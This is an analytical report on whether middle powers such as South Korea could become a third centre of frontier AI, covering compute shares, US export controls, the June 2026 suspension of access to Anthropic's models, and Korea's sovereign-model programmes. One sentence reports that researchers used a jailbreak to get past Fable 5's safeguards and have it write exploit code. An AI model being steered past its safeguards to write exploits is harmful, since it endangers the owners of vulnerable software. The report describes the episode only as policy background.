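# Which countries could become a third centre of frontier AI, and what that would do to the US-China race

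## What counts as a centre of frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai come next. Their best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from December 2026.

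Several other governments are now paying for "sovereign AI", meaning models or infrastructure that a state can build, run or control without another state's permission. Most are middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight in AI but no frontier developer of their own. If one of them, or a group acting together, began to train frontier models, the race between the United States and China would gain a third participant. How likely that is depends largely on what counts as a participant, since a government can own a very large data centre or a good chatbot without being close to the frontier.

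### What it takes to build a frontier model

To train a model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network, adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and then trains it further on tasks such as writing code. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. So far, more compute and more data have produced more capable models, a regularity known as the scaling laws. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper feature by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, says that belief in this regularity drives the whole industry, and that executives expect whoever has the most computing power to build the best systems and take most of the profit.

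The computing power comes from specialised chips, called GPUs or AI accelerators. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whichever company designed it. Money alone does not secure these chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in May that even American AI companies cannot get enough of them. The amount a developer needs also keeps rising. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a government that buys one big cluster and stops there falls behind quickly.

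Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates how much electricity and money a large AI data centre needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

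The developer then has to pay for the next model. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Each company's total expenses were two or three times its revenue. Investors cover such losses because they expect sales to grow. The combined annualised revenue of the American leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as those two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A state can replace the money from investors and customers for a while, but unless its developer found paying users, the state would have to pay again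 for each generation of models, at a higher price each time.

AI researchers and training data are spread more widely than chips. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and Stanford HAI finds that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Leading models do their initial training on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words). Much of that text comes from the public web, which a developer in Paris or Seoul can collect as well as one in San Francisco. According to one set of projections, the supply of human-written text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Text generated by other models has not yet proved a full substitute for it in initial training.

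A latecomer can also learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported in October 2026 that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts distillation among the main reasons Chinese models stay so close to American ones. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but it is less clear that it could ever produce a model better than the one it copies.

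### Four tests of a third centre

A third centre, in the sense used from here on, is a country or bloc outside the United States and China that repeatedly trains frontier models and itself decides on their training and release. That comes down to four tests:

- It trains models at the frontier.
- It does so in each generation, since a frontier model falls behind within months.
- It decides at home what its models learn, who may use them and when to withdraw them.
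- No foreign supplier can easily stop it.

Hosting a data centre does not by itself meet any of these criteria. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) reports that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and the firms that use it are Chinese. The Emirati company G42 will operate a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with several American companies. Epoch AI lists the campus among the largest projects anywhere, but hosting it does not settle who will train models there or on whose terms. Britain has the researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind in London, but DeepMind's American parent makes the final decision on what the laboratory releases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train their own models and decide how to release them, but those models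 trail the frontier.

The test about foreign suppliers is a matter of degree, and China is a hard case. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls, the rules that require a licence to send chips, equipment or model access abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule also ended a self-certification route for chip manufacturers, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent abroad about a fifth of their total compute and a third of the compute they can use to train their most advanced models. In its model, each additional tenth of this rented compute that the rule blocks adds a little over a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028.

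A simple extension of that arithmetic suggests that even perfect enforcement would delay China by about a year. That is a serious delay, but Chinese developers would keep training models because Huawei makes accelerators in China, though far fewer than Nvidia makes. A middle power that imports all its accelerators has no comparable fallback. The United States also depends heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the test cannot reasonably require full independence, only that a developer could keep going, perhaps more slowly, if a supplier's government blocked sales.

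### The threshold in California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 provides a threshold for the test of training at the frontier. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which developers build other systems) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

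As of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered in the twenty middle-power jurisdictions studied by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) had trained a model at or above 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It lists Mistral and Cohere as boundary cases that fall short on estimated compute.

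Schwab and colleagues studied how states regulate models built in other countries, and they used the threshold to decide which states to include. The absence of a frontier developer was therefore a condition for inclusion rather than a finding. The selection also relies on outside estimates of training compute, because developers increasingly withhold such details. An estimate could be wrong for a model near the threshold, but error is a less likely explanation for the absence of any such developer across twenty jurisdictions.

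The threshold is also fixed, so it becomes a weaker minimum requirement as frontier models use more compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A developer that crosses 10²⁶ in 2027 may therefore do so with a model well behind the best of that year.

### How much of the world's compute the two leaders have

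Analysts usually measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents so that they can add different chips together. They divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. By this measure, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI published this estimate on 27 October 2026, using customs records and production data.

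Other ways of counting give quite different results for the same two countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by the company that owns them. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* gives figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which measures data centres by their power capacity in gigawatts. The Institute for Progress compares only the compute available for training.

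| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of data centres, 2026 | about 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 2.3 to 1 | World Journal |
| Compute for training, October 2026 | – | – | about 16 to 1 | ServerNews |

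Figures for location and ownership differ because companies put chips in other countries. An Amazon data centre in Europe counts as European by location and American by ownership. China's ownership figure also leaves out two large groups of chips, those that Chinese firms rent abroad and those smuggled into the country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, though the true number might be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress puts the total compute available to Chinese firms, including chips they made, imported, smuggled or rented, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

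Neither method shows who uses a chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its data track ownership, not usage. This matters for a would-be third centre because the location figures put only about 18% of the world's AI compute outside the two leading countries, and some of that belongs to American companies or serves Chinese tenants.

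Gigawatts measure how much electricity a data centre can take, regardless of its chips, so they overstate China's computing power and will do the same for anyone else who announces a campus by its power supply. The SemiAnalysis totals are also for data-centre capacity in general. Goldman Sachs, which World Journal also cites, puts the computing power of Chinese chips per watt at 10% to 30% of that of imported ones. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a report on Epoch's Horinger study, gives a smaller gap, with a leading Chinese site reaching about 40% of the compute of an American site with the same power. By either estimate, China is short of good chips, not electricity.

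H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, all of which matter when a finished model serves many users. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index meant to capture these factors for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips explain much of the difference. They provide about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak compute, and one GB300 can do the work of eight older H200s, according to the technology site ixbt.com in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These are theoretical capacities, and in a trial with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted.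 Still, Chinese laboratories can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so the usual H100-equivalent figures probably understate the American lead in running agents.

Sources often quote the 16-to-1 ratio without specifying that it refers to training compute. 80,000 Hours gives it as the American advantage over China in AI computing power generally, whereas ServerNews reports it as an advantage in compute for training. The training figure is arguably the right one for judging who can build frontier models, but it does not describe the two countries' total stocks of compute.

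The American share of new AI compute is growing, according to Epoch's data. The United States received 60% to 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the investor newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch's chart. Older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China still appear in policy papers. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and describe the performance of the supercomputers in one dataset in the spring of 2025. Epoch's newer figures count chips supplied, so comparing them with the older ones cannot show that China's share has dropped by a third.

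### Counting models instead of chips

Rankings often compare countries by the number of "notable" models each produces. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The counts are based on a list by Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations.

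A model can qualify on citations alone, even if it is far from the frontier, and it then counts as much as the best model of the year. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so an international team can add to several countries' totals. The country totals don't show who controls a model. The companion tally by organisation counts DeepMind's work as Google's, wherever the researchers are based.

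The counts in that tally are also a loose guide to capability. LG AI Research, a South Korean corporate laboratory, has four notable models for 2025, as many as DeepSeek, and Anthropic has seven, fewer than Alibaba's eleven.

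## Why governments want their own models: the June 2026 suspension of access

Several governments were funding national models well before 2026. Their reasons became more pressing that June, when a US order cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American models for almost three weeks. Much of the later argument about whether a middle power should build a frontier model starts from that episode.

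### The restrictions, from April to July

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from general release. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. Free Press Journal reports that these countries include India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also join.

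Anthropic then released two newer products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They share one underlying model, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners. Within days, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, under an export-control directive, to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

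CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. ITPro traces this to Amazon researchers who had used a jailbreak to find software flaws and write code exploiting them. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

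On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, puts the number at around 20 organisations. The Next Web (2026) called this the first American frontier model to launch under a government-managed access list, a step beyond the voluntary reviews that President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a government request and says such a process should not become the "long-term default". Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, later wrote that the government had "barred" a public release. Fable 5 was still switched off, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

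Also on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put their number at around 100. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to give the government more early access to models that might affect national security. It was still trying to widen access to Mythos 5 and hoped to include foreign partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 on 7 July, and OpenAI released it broadly two days later.

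For most of this period, Americans had no more access to Fable 5 than anyone else. The government discriminated most clearly in the last days of June, when it had cleared only American organisations to use Mythos 5. How much the foreign Glasswing partners lost is uncertain, because the extension of 2 June gave them Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name. The practical damage abroad was probably small, but the precedent worried foreign governments. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls on models.

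### The argument from dependence

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the case for a national frontier model a few days after the suspension. As Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, presents it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The best models give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military advantage over users of weaker ones.
2. Other countries cannot rely on the United States for access to the best models.
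3. A country that wants to stay sovereign therefore needs a frontier model of its own, however much it costs.

Leicht calls himself a critic of this conclusion but thinks the evidence increasingly supports it. He thinks officials did not intend the order to harm allies and did not seriously consider that it might. They were worried about domestic security, and export controls were the strongest tool they could use at short notice. That makes the problem harder for allies, because a government that was never the target has little to negotiate about.

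The first premise is easiest to defend for security. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that hostile states and criminals will get near-frontier capabilities from stolen models, jailbreaks and open systems, so a country that defends itself with weaker AI will be less secure. The flaws found with Mythos Preview give this argument some support. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a much more extreme future in which superintelligent AI lets the United States produce 99% of world output. If that forecast is right, the first premise is hard to dispute, but few governments would spend hundreds of billions on the forecast alone.

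Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that governments need to build their own. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines, so no government can switch off a copy that a user already has. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are now sufficient for most business work at a fraction of the price of American proprietary ones. Brookings concludes that open-weight models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, and recommends keeping them as a fallback in case access to proprietary models fails. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, similarly argues that a model close to the frontier is good enough for manufacturing, health care and shipping.

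A hospital loses very little by scheduling appointments with a model six months behind the frontier, but six months is a long time in cyber defence. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A country that waited for an open-weight equivalent would get its defensive tool at about the same time as its attackers got theirs. It would also depend on foreign developers, mostly Chinese, continuing to publish their best models, and it would still need chips to run them. So the first premise looks strong for cyber defence and some military uses, but fairly weak for the rest of the economy.

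Examples from outside AI support the second premise, that access is unreliable. Gupta (2026) notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection off Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran at the White House's request. The countries that relied on these services had no say in either decision.

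The usual reply is that a country can bargain for access. Forethought suggests that the liberal democracies use America's need for allies as leverage, helping it stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to new technology. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends import deals with several suppliers, backed by less advanced models at home. The guarantee has to come from the US government, because the 12 June directive bound Anthropic and would have overridden any contract with the company. But Leicht doubts that any agreement or economic interest reliably binds the current administration. The US can also ask a lot in return. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, written before the suspension, notes that Washington had used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

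The episode is good evidence that a country can lose access without warning, for reasons unrelated to that country. It is much weaker evidence that access would stay cut off for long, because the government reversed itself within three weeks and both companies wanted to sell as widely as they could.

Someone who accepts both premises might still think that a government should spend its money on using AI instead of owning it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued in February that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and public services. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation describes these countries as having working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and as free of the need to win a race they were never going to win. This is persuasive about where most of the economic gains lie. But the more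 thoroughly a country builds a foreign model into its hospitals and ministries, the more it loses when somebody cuts off access. Adoption therefore makes the problem of June 2026 worse unless the country can switch quickly to something else.

The argument also assumes that a national model would be out of Washington's reach. Gupta objects that building at home still requires foreign chips and cloud infrastructure, and RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* expects rapid AI progress to frustrate ambitions for autonomy and perhaps widen the gap between middle powers and great powers. But a chip embargo does its damage more slowly than a loss of model access. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening, whereas chips that a country has already installed keep working after an embargo, and the country falls behind over months and years as its rivals buy newer ones.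 A national developer would therefore give a government time to react, which may be worth a good deal, but hardly "however much it costs". The European Council on Foreign Relations accepts that national models are more secure but thinks them too expensive for individual states. Leicht accordingly proposes that a coalition of democracies take on the project.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

People disagree over these premises partly because they disagree about how the technology will develop. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) reduces that uncertainty to two variables. These are the speed at which the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform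 or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a few develop systems that nobody else can easily copy, partly because the developers have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap between American and Chinese systems grows, and Washington has the means and the motive to ration the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June restrictions as the beginnings of such a regime. They advise some middle powers in this world to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

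Whether a frontier model is worth building also depends partly on these two variables. If the premium is small, a country can download something nearly as good, and a frontier model of its own is mainly expensive insurance. Fast progress makes that insurance more expensive, because the model needs replacing sooner. If the premium is large, owning a frontier model is valuable, and the speed of progress determines whether a latecomer can build one. The case for building is strongest when the premium is large and progress is slow, because the leaders' advantage lasts long enough to be worth matching, and a developer that needed several years to catch up would find the frontier roughly where it had expected.

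A country needs its own model most in Chokepoint World, but it also has the least chance of getting one there, because the frontier advances while its data centres are still under construction and the government that rations models can also ration chips. Leicht's argument differs from the Carnegie scenarios here, since he says that in much the same world a frontier project might become the only option left. The choice between them depends on whether supply-chain leverage would work on an American administration that was not thinking about its allies. A frontier project is a poor use of money if that leverage would work, but even one with low odds might be defensible if it would not.

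Governments have to choose before they know which scenario they are in, and the scenario may change. Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the variables are connected, because progress that comes from ever more compute may also favour the leading country. They regard supply-chain leverage as useful in almost every scenario and advise governments to keep their options open elsewhere. They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large bet that paid off. The premium probably differs by use, which makes the choice harder. On the evidence above, it was already small for office work in mid-2026 and large for finding software flaws, so one country could be in two of these scenarios at once.

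### Chatham House's four strategies

Most of what middle powers can do falls short of building a frontier model. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes four strategies. It came out in February and was updated in March, so it does not cover the June suspension.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main drawback |
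|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, whose company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines | Needs large investment in a niche that may lose its importance |
| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
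| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries | European Union | Needs trust and discipline among the members |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with national capacity in critical areas | Japan, Singapore | Takes great technical skill and may arouse suspicion on all sides |

The June 2026 suspension was a fair test of alignment with a superpower, and the strategy did badly because the directive covered every foreign national, with no exception for close partners. Chatham House advises aligned countries to get written guarantees that specify when the superpower may suspend access, and the episode strengthens the case for doing so. It did not put governments off alignment, though. The European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, in late June.

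Specialisation gives a country leverage, as the Carnegie scenarios also suggest, but only over a government that considers the consequences before acting. That leverage is also slow to take effect. Withholding chip-making equipment would hurt American companies over years, but the suspension ended within weeks.

A country with a wide enough range of alternatives would have coped best. Chatham House recommends that governments reserve funds and agree on alternative suppliers in advance so that they can replace a provider quickly. Customers who used both Anthropic and OpenAI would still have found both companies' newest models restricted in the last days of June. Protection against US restrictions therefore requires a model that no American company controls, which for most countries currently means an open-weight one.

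Of the four options, only sharing leads towards a third centre. Chatham House mentions proposals for a jointly governed model, organised like the aircraft maker Airbus, but it values sharing mainly because a bloc is harder to isolate or coerce than a single country. It says the EU will not become a frontier AI leader.

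## South Korea

South Korea is trying to build national models without waiting for a coalition. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the country the clear leader in sovereign AI. The government has two programmes: a competition among Korean developers that began in 2025, and a much larger frontier project that it plans to start in March 2027.

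### A competition with elimination rounds

In June 2025 the government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project to develop a large model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. Fifteen consortia entered, and in August 2025 the government selected five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The science ministry planned to assess them about every six months, drop the weakest each time and move its resources to the others. The last two would get support until the end of 2027.

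The ministry wanted a model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that the comparison is with models released in the previous six months, so the target rises whenever a leading laboratory releases a better model.

The subsidies covered chips, data and researchers. For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the government's whole budget for the competition at about $350 million, which is very small by American laboratories' standards.

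Benchmarks counted for 40% of a team's score, expert review for 35% and user tests for 25%. NC AI came last in the first round, which should have left four teams, but the government also disqualified Naver. Naver's model used separate neural networks, called encoders, to convert images and sound into a form the language model could process, and its vision and audio encoders came from Alibaba's Qwen models. The government had not made clear what teams could borrow from open models. It decided only after teams had submitted their work that they could use foreign architectures but had to train every component themselves, starting from untrained weights. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to reinstate it.

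The ruling makes sense if the aim is to build know-how, because a team that borrows an encoder has not shown that it can train one. It adds little protection against a foreign supplier cutting off access, since Naver had already downloaded the weights.

The government held an extra contest to fill the gap and chose Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people. Motif had spun out of Moreh, a Korean AI infrastructure company, in February 2025.

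### Why Motif lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the second round and that Motif was out. Yet the company's new model, Motif 3, had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from an independent tester. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the averages and gaps for each part of the assessment:

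| Part of the assessment | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert review | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User tests | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The Artificial Analysis index determined only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained in a briefing transcribed in Ahn Se-jun's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (2026). A Korean state agency's tests determined the other 15. Motif led Upstage by 10 points on the index. If the ministry converted index scores in simple proportion, that lead was worth 2.5 points, and a team could lose twice as much in the user tests. The result is therefore less strange than it looks, if the user tests and the expert review measured something useful.

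Kan and colleagues question the user tests and the expert evaluation, and report that Motif came last in both. The user tests were not blind, so people may have favoured famous companies. The experts graded things like "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which a conglomerate has an advantage. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad, although the competition's rules require every team to publish its technical components.

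The ministry said that Motif's technology was world-class but that its model was less usable than the others. It refused to publish the detailed scores, saying they might harm the company. Ryu said no single part of the assessment had decided the outcome, but Money Today reports that the user tests had the most influence. Some people had also accused teams of tuning their models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

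If the goal is to get near the frontier, unblinded impressions from a few hundred people are weak grounds for dropping Motif, the team that had done best on independent benchmarks. The government did have good reason to ask users, since it wants ministries and factories to use a national model, and the panels included 49 professionals and 185 members of the public. Each of the three remaining teams now gets about 1,000 GPUs for six months, worth roughly 40 billion won ($30 million). Motif gets no special support but can apply to other government programmes, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

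### What $15 million of compute bought

Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13.2 billion of them for each token. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks to save computation. *Motif 3* (2026), the company's technical report, says that the initial training used about 12.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

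6 × (13.2 × 10⁹) × (12.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a hundredth of the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53. The estimate leaves out later training on tasks, but this training would have to increase the total about a hundredfold to reach the threshold.

Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at September 2026 prices. The company had raised just $17 million and had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Motif 3 scored 47, making it the best open-weight model from outside China. The best American open-weight models, Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored lower.

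A good model is cheap enough by government standards that almost any middle power could afford to build one, and doing so would train some researchers. But better Chinese models are free to download, so the main benefit would be having a domestic model if Chinese developers stop publishing theirs.

Motif 3 is still behind the frontier. In the same August results, it had about three quarters of the top score, which was Claude Opus's 63. Fable 5 scored 62 and GPT-5.6 scored 61. Money Today says a model needed more than 57 to meet the 95% goal, but 95% of the top score is almost 60. According to Kan and colleagues, a gap of ten points or more has nearly always meant a step change in capability, such as the move from GPT-4o to o1.

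These scores are comparable only with others from the same month. Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta) 智能、性能与价格分析* shows that the index has since moved to version 5.0.1, and *Motif 3*, on Opper's benchmark results site, lists the model at 33.6 on another version of the index.

The $15 million also excludes salaries, data and the cost of earlier research by others. Motif 3's design builds on multi-head latent attention and manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which DeepSeek developed and published. A leader has to pay for failed designs that a follower can skip by starting from ones known to work. Motif's result is therefore very weak evidence of what the remaining 16 points would cost, which might be ten times as much or a thousand.

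### The frontier programme for 2027

The ministry concluded that its competition would not close the gap. In May and June 2026 it consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on a far larger scale. Ryu said that models had improved much faster since Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and that giving each team 1,000 GPUs was not enough to keep up. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, proposed a separate frontier project costing more than 3.5 trillion won, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily.

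By September the figure was 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion, about ten times the budget of the competition. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, breaks down the relevant parts of the budget proposal:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class
- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data
- 25 billion won for training specialists in generative AI

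The state will buy equity, so that the public shares in any profits, and the companies must match its money with private funding (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The ministry plans to choose a lead developer by competitive tender, perhaps as early as February 2027, and start the project in March. Single companies, consortia and special-purpose companies can apply, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. The state-owned Korea Development Bank must first review the investment. As of early October, the ministry had not decided whether to allow foreign investors.

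The stated target is lower than the programme's name suggests. At a press conference on 2 October (transcribed in Ahn 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*), Ryu said that aiming to match American companies was unrealistic. He thought Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and the same amount from investors. He also called the 95% goal vague and said the ministry was working with experts on a more specific one.

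The best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about half a year, so Korea would have a reasonable claim to be a third centre if it matched them and kept pace. The chips would allow a serious attempt. A Vera Rubin GPU is several times as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them could pass SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a single training run of a few months. But the whole programme, including private money, would cost roughly $7 billion, about as much as Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which is small by American standards, and it would buy only one generation of chips.

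#### Whether it duplicates the competition

Critics asked what the frontier project would add, since the competition already aimed at 95% of frontier performance. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists, leaving little reason to continue the competition. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports both objections and the minister's reply that the programmes serve different needs. The competition is meant to spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier project is for cyber defence and scientific problems that earlier models could not solve.

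The reply is only partly convincing. Bae also said the competition should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models used around the world. The best of those are Chinese, so this is nearly the same target Ryu gave for the frontier programme.

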